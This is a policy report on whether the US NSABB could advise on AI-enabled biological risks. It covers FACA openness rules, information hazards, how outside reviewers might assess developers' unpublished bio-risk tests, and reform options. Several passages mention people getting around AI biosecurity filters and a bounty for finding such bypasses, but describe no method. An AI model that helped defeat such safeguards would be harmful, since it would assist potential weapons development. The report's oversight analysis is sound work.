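The bird flu review is the best evidence that the board can move fast. The researchers submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature* in October 2011, and by December the board had recommended withholding key details. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reports that the board reversed that advice in March 2012, after the researchers supplied more data. The board reached this second decision in a two-day meeting.

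The board faced an unusually narrow question, whether journals should publish two particular papers. It also already had a way to weigh the risks. In its March findings, the board credited frameworks it had developed earlier for judging whether to communicate dual-use research, so the slow work of 2005 to 2007 helped speed up the later reviews.

The reversal also shows that when the board advises quickly, members may have to decide before they have all the relevant evidence, then meet again when more arrives. A journal can hold a paper back in the meantime, but a developer that has already let people download a model can't retrieve the copies if the board changes its advice three months later. The board observed in 2012 that scientists should identify dual-use problems early in a project, rather than when a manuscript is ready to publish. An AI developer would likewise need the board's criteria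 before training or release, even if the board could review a finished model within weeks.

Standing criteria with scheduled updates would meet that need better than a new study for each type of model. The board would do one long study to settle the principles, then keep the tests, examples and thresholds in a separate annex. A working group could review the annex every four months and bring any changes to the full board for a vote. For the antibody-escape tool, an update might replace an old comparison model or add a recently discovered way around a safeguard. Such updates would require far less work from NIH's limited staff than a full policy review.

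The board has some precedent for reviewing its advice in light of new science. In October 2010 it heard how recent advances, including the creation of a bacterial cell controlled by a chemically synthesised genome, related to its report on synthetic biology. The members had discussed a draft of that report only ten months earlier, so they could compare the existing advice with the new science without starting another full inquiry. The board was still meeting fairly regularly at the time.

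Updates would not remove the government's delay, and a new threshold would do little if an agency took 14 months to adopt it. An agency could shorten the delay by accepting the principles once and putting the changing details in its grant guidance, subject to its own approval of each update. The White House evidently thinks agencies can write guidance fairly quickly, since its July 2026 policy gives them 180 days. The arrangement would also depend on NIH's officer calling the meetings, and two or three missed updates would leave an outdated annex that still carried the board's authority. An expiry date on each annex would at least warn readers that the details needed checking.

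### What a late answer to the AI charge could still offer

If the board had answered the 2024 charge in November 2025, a year after receiving it, much of its advice could still have been useful. The advice most likely to have remained useful was on educating scientists, weighing risks and benefits in published *in silico* research, and matching safeguards to a model's risks. Advice on sharing would also have remained useful where it concerned permanent features of a release, such as the loss of control over a model once it is downloaded.

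Only part of the work on the testing task would have remained useful. Advice to include a comparison group, or to measure what a model can do separately from what it usually agrees to do, would apply to later models, but the test results would not. The board also could not assume that a question set was still difficult enough to tell newer models apart.

Some advice on customer checks would also have lasted longer than the rest. A company would still have reason to confirm that someone asking for access to a restricted biological model works at a real laboratory. But its filters for dangerous requests would need regular testing as users found new ways around them, so the board's endorsement of a particular filter could soon be out of date. NIH partly anticipated this problem when it asked the board to draw on "current and future" federal guidelines for managing misuse, rather than only the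 draft available in 2024.

The first part of the charge to go out of date was its threshold, which depended on the 2024 policy and had little to do with AI's pace. Even if the board had matched its fastest recent time of 13 months, it would have finished more than half a year after the President ordered that policy replaced.

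## Open-meeting rules and information that is dangerous to publish

To answer the 2024 charge usefully, the board would have to draw partly on evidence that it could not safely publish. The most informative tests of a model's biological abilities are often unpublished, while the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) gives the public access to the board's meetings and papers. The act's exceptions mainly protect state secrets, business secrets and personal privacy, and dangerous biological information can fall outside all three.

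### What FACA opens to the public

The United States Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023) requires NIH to announce each board meeting in the Federal Register. NIH must normally publish the notice at least 15 days ahead. Under regulations from the General Services Administration (GSA), the notice lists the topics and states whether NIH plans to close any part of the meeting. The President can waive the notice for reasons of national security.

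The meeting itself must be open. Members of the public may attend, address the board or send it written statements, subject to reasonable rules. Under such rules, NIH accepted only written comments in November 2024.

The public can also inspect the board's papers, including drafts, working papers and studies. This right covers documents "made available to" the board as well as those its members write, so a developer's private test report becomes a board record once the members receive it. The board must keep detailed minutes of who attended, what they discussed and concluded, and which reports they received. GSA must arrange for at least eight copies of each of the board's reports to be filed with the Library of Congress, with consultants' background papers where appropriate.

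FACA also requires the board's membership to be fairly balanced in points of view and in the functions the board has to perform. Balance matters most when NIH closes a meeting, because only the members can then object to a weak argument.

Openness can make technical advice more accurate as well as more accountable. If a developer's test report were public, a researcher outside the board might notice that the test questions had appeared in the model's training data, which would make a high score nearly meaningless. The board's five listed members could easily miss that, since none of them specialises in machine learning.

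### Closed meetings, withheld papers and private working groups

FACA borrows its grounds for closing a meeting from the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976, which opened the meetings of federal agencies run by boards or commissions. ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States, confirms that the same exemptions apply to advisory committees. The Sunshine Act lists ten grounds, and five of them could plausibly apply to AI-enabled biology:

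- national defence or foreign policy information that officials have properly classified
- information that another federal statute specifically protects
- trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that someone has supplied in confidence
- personal information whose release would clearly be an unwarranted invasion of privacy
- information whose early release would probably frustrate a proposed agency action to a significant degree

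The other five concern matters such as bank supervision, law-enforcement files and litigation. NIH routinely closes grant-review meetings on the commercial and privacy grounds.

To close part of a board meeting, the designated federal officer asks the Secretary of Health and Human Services for approval and cites a specific ground. The department's lawyers review the request, and the Secretary gives a written decision with reasons. GSA's regulations generally allow 30 days for this before the meeting notice is published. Counting the notice period, a closed session normally takes about six weeks to arrange.

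Closing a meeting provides only limited secrecy. The Secretary's decision removes the public's right to attend and speak only during the portion of the meeting that qualifies for closure. NIH still has to announce the session and keep minutes, and the board must publish a summary of its activities at least once a year. Under the charter on NIH's page, the board also votes on its recommendations in public unless the Secretary has closed the meeting.

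A separate law, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), determines whether the public can read the papers from a closed session. Several of its nine exemptions closely resemble the grounds for closing a meeting. But the exemption for memos within and between agencies, which includes drafts and advice that officials write before a decision, has no counterpart in the Sunshine Act. An agency therefore can't close a meeting merely because the members want to talk frankly about a half-finished analysis. The Justice Department concluded in 1988 that this exemption does not normally cover an advisory committee's own drafts.

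Everyone at a session on classified material needs an official reason to see the material and a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation. The board's 2024 charter does not mention clearances. It requires members to be eligible to serve as special government employees, but that status does not include a clearance. The board's closed national security briefing in January 2007 suggests that at least some members had clearances then. NIH's roster does not show which of the five current members have them.

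If only two of the five held security clearances, they would be one short of a quorum. The charter bases the quorum on members who are not recused, so the other three might solve the problem by recusing themselves, although the only example it gives of a reason for recusal is a conflict of interest. Several ex officio members work in defence and intelligence and probably hold clearances, but they have no vote.

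The NSABB's working groups can interview developers and write drafts in private, as long as the full board then seriously discusses the result. FACA defines an advisory committee to include "any subcommittee or other subgroup", but GSA's regulations generally exempt a group from the open-meeting rules if it reports only to its parent committee. The exemption does not apply if the parent adopts the group's advice without further deliberation. Even when a group meets in private, the charter opens subcommittee records to the public unless a FOIA exemption applies.

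Congress exempted committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency from FACA altogether, but the NSABB has no such exemption.

### Three kinds of secret

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information. His categories include specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and general ideas, even without the details needed to carry them out. Drawing attention to something already public can also increase the risk, because it shows a malicious person which of many available facts is worth pursuing.

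A single biological design tool can create all three hazards. Its list of predicted mutations is hazardous data, and the discovery that such a tool works may be a hazardous idea. A public hearing about an obscure paper describing the tool could bring it to the attention of people who might misuse it. The board could create this last risk before the hearing, because its Federal Register notice has to list the meeting's topics. Writers on biosecurity also risk drawing attention to the work they discuss. Matt (2026), in the newsletter *Five Things*, criticised a preprint after suggesting that its host website might want to take it down.

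*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), by Gregory Lewis and four co-authors, argues that existing security practices in biology cope badly with dangerous information. It recommends anticipating hazards before the work begins, comparing how much a result would help well-meaning and malicious people, and releasing the result in the way that most favours well-meaning people. The comparison is especially useful for AI models. A warning that a type of DNA screening misses certain designs may help the few companies that can fix the gap far more than it helps an attacker, provided the companies hear it first.

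Information hazards overlap with classified information and trade secrets, but each is defined differently. Information is hazardous because of what people could do with it. It is classified because an official has decided that its release would damage national security. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, limits classification to information that the government owns, produces or controls, and excludes basic research not clearly related to national security. A trade secret has commercial value because competitors don't know it. A customer list can be a trade secret without endangering anyone. A method for making a toxin, published in an old journal, may be hazardous even though it is neither classified nor commercially valuable.

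Developers often withhold all of these together. Anthropic says it removed proprietary information, information that could help "threat actors", and preliminary analyses from the public version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). If the NSABB asked for the full version, the Secretary could probably close a meeting to protect the proprietary information. Information that could help threat actors would qualify only if it was also proprietary, classified or protected by another statute. Preliminary analyses would rarely qualify on their own.

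The table applies the same test to other evidence that the board might need.

| Evidence | Closest ground for closure | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| A company's unpublished test results | Confidential commercial information | The ground protects the company's business, so it weakens if the company no longer treats the results as private |
| Dangerous test questions written by a university group | Confidential commercial information | The group may have no commercial interest in them |
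| Dangerous test questions written by a federal agency | Classified information | Someone must first classify them, and the commercial ground covers only information from outside the government |
| A way around a company's safeguards, found by an outside researcher | Confidential commercial information | The company did not supply the information and may not be able to keep it secret |
| Users' conversations with a chatbot | Personal privacy | The ground protects identities, but the biology may remain dangerous after someone removes the names |

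The first row is the strongest case for closing a meeting. In 2019 the Supreme Court interpreted similar wording in FOIA to cover commercial information that its owner normally keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. A company's test results would often meet that standard. But their protection would depend on how the company handles them, and the danger to the public would have no legal weight. A university with equally dangerous results could have a much weaker claim.

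The last row is the most relevant to cases of actual misuse. Anthropic's September 2026 report on scientists getting around its biological safeguards described five cases but withheld the scientists' names, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. It also counted about 35 potentially concerning research efforts over 30 days, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, but did not name the institutions or countries. Anthropic argues that AI companies increasingly see evidence of threats that governments lack. The law-enforcement ground would be hard to use for such evidence because the company collected it for its own purposes.

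Congress can protect dangerous information by statute, as it did when it shielded some details about laboratories in the Select Agent Program from FOIA requests. That protection concerns where dangerous pathogens are and how laboratories guard them, so it would not cover a test of an AI model.

Secrecy also has drawbacks, even where the law permits it. At the National Academies workshop on publishing computational biology, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, one of Lewis's co-authors, argued that restrictions on influenza research had left gaps in what scientists know about the H5N1 virus now circulating in birds and cows. She also cited a Cold War study by the Academies, which concluded that the country would gain more security from open scientific achievement than from secrecy. According to the National Academies, Valda Vinson of *Science* told the workshop that editors consult several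 experts in borderline cases and have no good general solution.

### What happened in private during the H5N1 review

The board's review of the two bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012 shows why members need to see dangerous evidence and why outsiders distrust a process they can't watch. The members read the full manuscripts, including the mutations and the methods, and in December 2011 advised the journals to withhold key details. The public learned of the recommendation and the general reasons for it. The main finding was already known because Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two teams, had described his results at a conference that September. Under Bostrom's distinction between ideas and data, the board was trying to contain the data after the idea had spread.

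At the closed meeting of 29–30 March 2012, the members considered revised manuscripts, evidence from influenza experts, unpublished epidemiological data and security information. They then voted unanimously to support full publication of one paper and 12 to 6 to support publication of the other. Outside scientists could later read the board's findings, but not all the evidence that had changed the members' minds.

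The best-known criticism of the meeting came from Michael Osterholm, a University of Minnesota epidemiologist who took part as a member of the board. He complained in a letter to NIH that the agenda and choice of speakers had favoured publication. Other members disagreed. The public had not been able to watch the meeting, so it had only the participants' conflicting accounts to judge whether the speakers were one-sided.

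Osterholm complained about who chose the evidence, and secrecy made his complaint harder to address. The same officials could have arranged a one-sided meeting in public, but other influenza researchers could then have pointed out what was missing.

The journals published both papers in mid-2012, which allowed outside scientists to judge the board's final advice. If a board advised on a developer's confidential tests, outside scientists might never be able to judge its advice, because the company could keep the results private indefinitely.

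The government later asked the board about this problem. In 2019 Marc Lipsitch of Harvard University and Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University criticised the Department of Health and Human Services for approving risky influenza experiments through a panel whose members and reasoning it kept secret. NIH's January 2020 charge to the board included the balance between security and "public transparency" when sharing information about enhanced pandemic pathogens. In 2024 NIH asked the board a related question, how to reduce information hazards from published *in silico* research.

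### A recommendation based on unpublished tests

Suppose NIH asks the board when a biological design tool should be available only to approved users, and the most relevant evidence comes from a company whose tool predicts which genetic changes would help a virus escape antibodies. In a private test, 40 of the tool's 100 highest-ranked predictions matched changes that laboratories had already found to be effective, compared with 15 for the best tool that anyone can download. The company will not publish the predictions or the laboratory data.

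A participant in the National Academies workshop proposed that experts should review a model before publication if it can design a new pathogen with high fidelity. The board could start from that rule, but it would have to decide what counts as high fidelity and whether an improvement from 15 to 40 is enough. It would also need to know whether the 40 was genuine, because if the laboratory data had been in the tool's training set, the tool might have memorised the answers and could do much worse on an unfamiliar virus. Only someone with the test data and a description of the training set could check this.

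The board could recommend precautions without proof that the tool was dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections as a precaution because, after testing, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model could help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. But the board would need to know how strongly the evidence supported such a precaution, since restricting access would also slow vaccine researchers.

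In a closed session, all five members could read the results and question the company's scientists. The Secretary could close only the discussion of the results, on the commercial ground, and leave the vote and the debate about the threshold open. The public could then hear the members argue about whether a rise from 15 to 40 should matter in principle, without learning which predictions were correct. Most people would probably accept this more readily than a fully closed meeting.

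The accuracy of a closed review would depend on who attended. A virologist could examine the individual predictions, which no public summary could safely include, but the members would need an outside machine-learning specialist to check for memorisation. Nobody outside the meeting could correct a mistake that everyone in it made. The test report would also become a government record. NIH could probably withhold it from a FOIA request as long as the company kept it confidential, but more people would handle it, and NIH would have to store it securely for years.

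A cleared working group that published a summary would expose the dangerous details to fewer people. The designated federal officer could form a group of three, including an outside machine-learning specialist with a vote, and the group could spend weeks on the data instead of an afternoon. If it also needed intelligence about people trying to obtain such tools, its members would need clearances. A clearance would show that a member had passed a background check, but it would give no legal right to see the company's results. To protect those, the company would rely on a confidentiality agreement and on the federal law that makes it a crime for government employees to disclose confidential business information without authority.

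Choosing only people who already had clearances would favour former officials and defence researchers over university scientists, so the group might give too little weight to the benefits of open research. The Secretary could avoid this by sponsoring clearances for new members, but the background investigations would take time.

The public summary would be the hardest part to write. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, proposes sharing the results of biological safety tests in tiers. A developer would release information more widely only when it was highly confident that this would create no information or attention hazard. The forum recommends publishing high-level findings in general, except for some that would confirm a specific new threat. In this example, the group could probably publish that the tool clearly outperformed existing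 ones and keep the predictions private. Whether to publish the figures of 40 and 15 would be harder to decide, because they would help readers judge the recommendation but also show an attacker that the tool was worth obtaining.

The rest of the board would then have to discuss the recommendation without seeing most of the evidence. If the members simply approved it, the working group might lose its exemption from FACA's open-meeting rules, because the full board would not have really deliberated. If they discussed it seriously, they could misunderstand the summary or weaken a recommendation that the evidence supported. The group could reduce this problem by publishing its method and its main doubts. For instance, it could report, without naming any mutation, that it had looked for memorised answers and found none.

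The company could instead let an independent organisation read the full report and publish a judgement that the board could use. In 2026 SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report and published its results. It called the review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. The public version of Anthropic's report redacts one appendix entirely, including its title.

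SecureBio has the mix of skills that the board lacks. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that the organisation's AI team tripled in size in 2025 and covers virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy. A reviewer like this could test the example tool for memorisation before the board met. The reviewer would have to protect the tool's predictions, but they would never have to enter NIH's files, so this route would be the safest for the board. The reviewer's published judgement would become a board record, which would be harmless because the judgement would already be public.

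Reviewers can remain independent enough to publicly criticise a company that gives them private material. Anthropic gave METR additional private material for its review of another section of the same report, on the risk that AI would automate research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, and promised another if the final changes materially affected its opinion (METR, 2026).

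Reviewers can establish considerably more when they have access to unpublished data. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. For the rest, the companies had published too little for outsiders to interpret the results. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which relied on public evidence about a later Anthropic model, agreed with the company that the model probably could not replace the experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers suspected that one test had understated the model's ability, because they estimated that human participants had received two to ten times the model's resources, but they could not be certain without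 more information. Citing SecureBio's work, they recommended giving an outside assessor all the private data behind such a decision and answers to follow-up questions.

The main weakness is that the developer usually decides whether a review happens. The same critics found no sign that Anthropic had commissioned an outside chemical and biological review of Mythos 5.1, although it had done so for other risks. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) notes that a trust with authority to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 report had not requested one. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that governments require developers of the most advanced models to engage external evaluators, which would remove some of the developers' discretion.

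Reviewers also depend on developers in less obvious ways. Epoch AI lists a SecureBio virology test among the three question sets that developers used most often. SecureBio has an interest in developers continuing to use its tests. This does not show bias, but the board would want to know about any payments. A company could also choose a reviewer it expected to be sympathetic. NIH could reduce both problems by selecting the reviewer itself, if the company agreed.

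Even an independent reviewer with full access can miss what the developer has failed to record. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that a setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging of dangerous requests. When Anthropic searched the transcripts, it flagged 1,197 as high risk, including 757 from its own teams. Someone who read only the company's February report would have had little chance of finding the gap, because the usual records of flagged requests did not exist. For the example tool, a reviewer should ask for a sample of the raw results and run some independent tests.

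For this question, the board would do best to have an outside reviewer chosen by NIH examine the company's results, and then question the reviewer in public about the threshold. It would need a closed session only if the company and the reviewer disagreed about details that neither could safely publish. If the recommendation also depended on intelligence, a working group with security clearances would make more sense. But the board could not require the outside review, because it has no power to make a company share its results.

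## Adding AI expertise and powers to the existing board

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to enlarge the NSABB to advise on AI. Biosecurity groups have tended to ask for new bodies instead. *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) backed a federal commission's idea of an independent group to assess the risks of AI models for biology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) offers a framework for a new federal agency. The Congressional Research Service's November 2026 review of what Congress could do about AI and biosecurity does not mention the board.

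Expanding the board's expertise and powers is still worth considering because the board already has a legal basis, 20 empty seats and an assignment on AI. Its chair, Rachel Levinson, described that assignment as developing a "roadmap" on AI when the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025) announced her appointment. The Secretary of Health and Human Services could make some of the necessary changes immediately, but others need a new charter, and a few need an act of Congress.

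### Changes the Secretary could make now

The Secretary could fill the empty seats with machine-learning researchers without amending anything. The Secretary could also add a non-voting seat for the Department of Commerce, to give the board a regular link to the people who test AI models at CAISI.

Hopkins and colleagues recommend deciding a risk-assessment group's duties before choosing its members, so that the members' expertise fits the work. They had a new group in mind, but the advice also applies to the NSABB. The 2024 charge depends on a policy that no longer exists, so the Secretary should rewrite the charge before appointing anyone.

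The same paper offers a possible replacement for the charge's threshold. It gives priority to AI capabilities that would make it easier to reintroduce extinct or laboratory-held viruses with pandemic potential, or to create new or enhanced agents that could start a pandemic. This threshold describes what a model can do without referring to federal policy, so it would still apply after the policy changes. It would leave out toxins and diseases that do not spread between people, which the 2024 charge partly covered. The Secretary could add them, but this would give the board more work.

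These steps would supply most of the missing expertise and give the board a usable question, but members still could not choose the next one. A later Secretary could also withdraw the charge and dismiss the new members.

### Changes that need a new charter

If the charter lapsed in April 2026, HHS must file a new one before new members can meet. Filing can be quick once the text is ready. According to NIH, Secretary Xavier Becerra signed the last charter on 4 April 2024, three days before its filing date. HHS could make several other changes when it files the new charter.

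Adding machine learning and statistics to the list of possible fields would have little legal effect, since the list is not exhaustive. But the addition would make a board with no AI specialists harder for a future Secretary to defend.

A standing AI subcommittee would do more. The designated federal officer can already create one, but a new charter could require it. AI researchers could then vote on draft advice without joining the full board, and meet monthly to examine new models, in private where necessary. The full board would still have to deliberate on the subcommittee's drafts, so working quickly would gain the subcommittee little if the board met once a year.

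The charter could also instruct the officer to approve any meeting that a majority of members requests. The officer would keep the statutory power to adjourn the meeting, but could no longer prevent a discussion by doing nothing.

HHS has less freedom over the board's scope. It could state that biomedical research includes building and releasing computer models for use in it, which would settle most doubts about genome models. It could also restore the old clause that let the Secretary send the board any other issue, which could then include the effect of chatbots on the general public. But Congress has since defined the board's duties by statute, and critics could reasonably argue that a charter cannot extend them that far.

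HHS could easily reverse all these changes, because it has to renew the charter every two years and can rewrite it then.

### Changes only Congress could make

Congress would have to act to give the board lasting control over its work. The NSABB's statute sets no minimum number of meetings, provides no staff, and does not require agencies to respond to the board's advice.

Congress has been more generous to the National Biodefense Science Board. The U.S. Code's *National Biodefense Science Board and working groups* (2013) required that board to meet at least twice a year and let it hold hearings and take testimony when it saw fit. Other agencies could lend it employees without charge. Congress also authorised $1 million a year for the section that covers the board and related working groups, although that money isn't available until Congress appropriates it. In its call for new members in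 late 2026, ASPR still promises at least two public meetings a year.

Copying these provisions would give the NSABB a schedule and perhaps some money, but not full control of its agenda. The biodefence board meets "at the call of the Secretary", who also appoints its chair. Congress would also need to let a majority of NSABB members call a meeting and choose its subject, and to state that this right overrides the officer's usual power to approve meetings and agendas.

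Congress could also require agencies to respond to the board's advice. A 90-day deadline would be reasonable, since the U.S. Government generally expects the new independent third-party review body to review a research project within that time. An agency could still reject the advice, but it would have to publish its reasons. Congress could require the board to report regularly as well. The U.S. Code requires the advisory committee on engineering biology to report to the President and Congress at least every five years, but that would be much too infrequent for AI.

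None of these changes would let the board close a meeting simply because the information is dangerous. Congress could add that protection as well.

| Change | Who can make it | Requirement it helps meet | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint AI specialists | Secretary | Expertise | They cannot call a meeting |
| Issue a new AI charge | Secretary | Agenda, for one assignment | Officials still choose the next question |
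| Add a Commerce seat | Secretary | Expertise | Its holder cannot vote |
| Require an AI subcommittee | Secretary, by charter | Speed, and private study of sensitive evidence | The full board must still meet |
| Approve meetings that members request | Secretary, by charter | Agenda | A later Secretary can remove the rule |
| Include computer models in the scope | Secretary, by charter | Legal scope | Public use of chatbots remains doubtful |
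| Let members choose topics | Congress | Agenda | The Secretary still appoints the members |
| Fix a meeting schedule and provide staff | Congress | Speed | Agencies can still delay |
| Require agencies to respond | Congress | Speed, on the government's side | Agencies can still refuse |
| Protect dangerous biological information | Congress | Handling sensitive evidence | Companies can still withhold it |

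### The case for enlarging the board

The best argument for expanding the board is that it could begin without new legislation. Congress has already ordered HHS to have the board, so a willing Secretary could have it working on AI within months, while a new agency would first need a law, a budget and a director.

The board also offers regular contact with the officials who would use its advice. NIH lists 11 ex officio members, more than twice the number of voting members. The ex officio members include OSTP's deputy director for national security, the chief scientist of the Department of Homeland Security's research arm, and the head of the intelligence community's centre for biosecurity. OSTP's representative could take the board's advice directly to the new interagency group on AI and biology.

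Institutional memory is a weaker argument for using the existing board than it used to be. Shea described the board as a way to bring varied expertise to an area where security policy creates tension between agencies and the scientists they fund. In September 2017, the board helped plan a two-day workshop on how research institutions were applying the dual-use rules. But few members remain, and much of the board's experience is now in its published reports, which any other body could read.

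### Objections

NIH would remain the board's host, even when the board examined a model that NIH had funded. The 2022 review shows that scrutiny is still possible under this arrangement, and a charter rule on meetings requested by members would make it harder for officials to stall a review. The rule would not protect members from dismissal, so anyone who considers NIH's conflict of interest disqualifying should prefer a different host.

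New members would not give the board any power to make AI companies share their test results, and a company could refuse its request without penalty. Companies do cooperate with outsiders when it suits them. According to the Congressional Research Service, OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 to people who find ways around ChatGPT's biological safeguards, but OpenAI sets the terms of that competition. Even the biodefence board's statute only lets it "receive" evidence. The NSABB has more leverage over university developers, because NIH could make disclosure to the board a condition of its grants.

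A board for biomedical research might also treat AI as a side issue. In its 2022 charge, the government asked the board to reconsider the definition of dual-use research in light of biology's "convergence with other scientific disciplines and sectors", but this was one part of one task in a long review. Computation became the main subject only with the 2024 charge.

Members could also approach AI through the questions the board knows best, such as what scientists should publish. Hopkins and colleagues note that the board contributed to earlier guidance on publication, but they warn against relying on review at that stage because, by the time a paper is ready, its authors have often shared the dangerous information with collaborators without security measures. They want federal review before the work is funded or begins. The 2024 charge partly addresses this concern because it covers testing,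 release and deployment. A standing subcommittee would keep some members working on AI between other assignments, but the statute would still keep the board's main focus on research.

The Federation of American Scientists objects more generally to piecemeal fixes of this kind. It argues that responsibility for biosecurity is scattered across dozens of agencies, and that such fixes give an illusion of progress while the underlying failures get worse. The history of DNA synthesis supports part of this argument. The board gave its advice on synthesising dangerous pathogens in October 2006, and the White House was still issuing a new national screening policy in November 2026. More expertise on the board would not have prevented most of that delay. The federation also estimates that a dedicated agency would have introduced screening in 18 months, but this is a guess, since no such agency has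 ever existed.

The objection is a good reason not to treat enlarging the board as a complete solution. It is a weaker reason to leave the seats empty while Congress debates a new agency, as long as nobody uses the new appointments as an excuse to end that debate.

### A minimal version

A minimal version would need about six new members. Two should be machine-learning researchers who test language models, so that the board still has one if the other must withdraw over a conflict of interest. The others should be a developer of biological design tools, a statistician, a security specialist who tries to defeat safeguards, and a virologist. With the existing five members, the board would have 11 voting members and a quorum of six. This is a normal size for such a committee; the biodefence board has 13 voting members.

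Recruitment could also follow the biodefence board's model. ASPR gave applicants one month, from 22 October to 22 November 2026, and asked for a cover letter, a CV and one recommendation. The positions are unpaid, which might put off some machine-learning researchers, but NIH's cost estimate for the NSABB includes members' compensation.

The board could update its detailed advice every four months by holding three full meetings a year. HHS already planned for about three in the 2024 charter, so it would only need to hold the meetings it planned. The AI subcommittee would meet monthly between full meetings.

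The largest increase would be in staff time, from 0.2 person-years to about 2.0. One full-time employee would follow new models and prepare evidence. A second would split the year between drafting and administration, such as notices, minutes and ethics forms. This is a rough estimate, but it falls between the 1.5 person-years in the 2016 charter and the 4.0 in the 2012 charter. Two person-years would provide about 170 working days of support for each full meeting, compared with 17 under the 2024 estimate.

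| | 2024 charter or September 2026 roster | Minimal version |
|---|---|---|
| Voting members | 5 | 11 |
| Full meetings a year | About 3 planned, none listed since November 2024 | 3 held |
| Staff time, in person-years | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Cost of staff | $43,539 | About $435,000 |
| Other operating costs | $147,127 | About $65,000 to $325,000 |

The staff cost is based on the rate of pay in the 2024 charter. The range for other costs is wide because HHS did not specify how many members its estimate covered. If it covered a full board of 25, 11 members would cost about $65,000, but if it covered only five, the same 11 would cost about $325,000. The total would be between $500,000 and $760,000 a year, less than the $1 million that Congress authorised for the biodefence board and its related working groups.

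HHS could do all of this without Congress if it found the money in its existing budget. Even in the minimal version, the new charter should include the rule on member-requested meetings. Otherwise, the 11 members could wait as long for a meeting as the current five have.

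## Replacing the board with an independent body

A new body outside NIH would avoid the conflict of interest that comes with having a research funder as host, but it might still answer to the White House or depend on the companies whose AI models it had to judge. "Independence" can mean any of four things here:

- Independence from the funder: the agency that pays for the research does not control the body's decisions, meetings or staff.
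- Independence from the President: the President cannot dismiss members because of what they decide or advise.
- Independence from industry: members have no financial stake in the outcome, and the body does not rely on companies' goodwill.
- Independence in choosing topics: members can take up a question that nobody has sent them.

### The Life Sciences Research Security Board

The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board as an independent agency within the executive branch. Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, sponsored the bill. The board would make binding decisions on whether federal agencies may fund high-risk life-science research.

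The President would appoint nine members for up to two four-year terms. The executive director, who must be a distinguished life scientist, would chair the board. The other members would be five life scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. Nobody who had worked for the federal government in the previous three years could join, and all nine members would receive security clearances. The bill reserves no seat for a computer scientist, and the staff of up to 25 would need expertise in the life sciences or national security. The board could, however, set up an advisory panel of outside scientists, where a machine-learning researcher would fit most easily.

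Anyone applying for federal life-science funding would have to state, under penalty of perjury, whether the research was high-risk. The funding agency would check the statement and notify the board at least 30 days before making any life-science award. If the project was high-risk, the board would have 120 days to vote on whether the agency could fund it and to set minimum safety and security controls. The board could also choose to review a proposal that both the applicant and the agency had considered low-risk.

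The bill covers more computational work than the July 2026 policy, which excludes most of it. Its definition of high-risk research includes dual-use research of concern on listed dangerous pathogens, and research can qualify because of the "knowledge" or "information" it would produce. Its definition of life-science research includes bioinformatics. A university that wanted a federal grant to train a model of how influenza A viruses escape antibodies could therefore need the board's approval. The board would have the final say on what the definitions mean and could add new categories of research by majority vote.

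A Senate committee advanced the bill on 30 July 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics page *Risky Research Review Act of 2025*. PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act* listed the bill as on the Senate's calendar in June 2026 and the House version as still in committee. An earlier bill of the same name, the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2024), came out of committee in December 2024 and lapsed when that Congress ended weeks later. The present bill will also lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027. It does not mention the NSABB, so the existing board would remain in law beside the new one.

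### A single biosafety and biosecurity agency

Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025) make a broader proposal in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority*, which would put most federal oversight of risky biology under one regulator. They count at least eight programmes that share this job across four agencies and two departments. Gerald Parker, a co-author, had chaired the NSABB's meeting on AI two months earlier.

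The new authority would be separate from any department that funds, conducts or promotes life-science research. Its regulations would apply to all such research in the United States, whoever paid for it. It would take over the Select Agent Program, require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, and register laboratories that do high-risk work. A panel within the authority would review experiments on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Universities would review other dual-use research themselves and send the authority their results.

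Snyder and colleagues would keep the NSABB but move it into the authority. An office for technical assistance and policy research would look for risks from new technologies, and the authority would "convene and house" advisory boards, including the NSABB. The board's new host would have no high-risk grants to defend, which would meet the main objection to NIH as host. The board would also have colleagues whose job was to follow the technology, which would probably help with the shortage of staff time.

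A single agency would be best placed to regulate privately trained AI models, because its powers would not depend on whether a developer receives grants. But none of the regulatory duties in Snyder and colleagues' summary concerns AI models, and they base the review of dual-use research on the 2024 policy, which excluded *in silico* work. Either Congress or the agency would have to extend the rules to models.

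### The independent third-party review body

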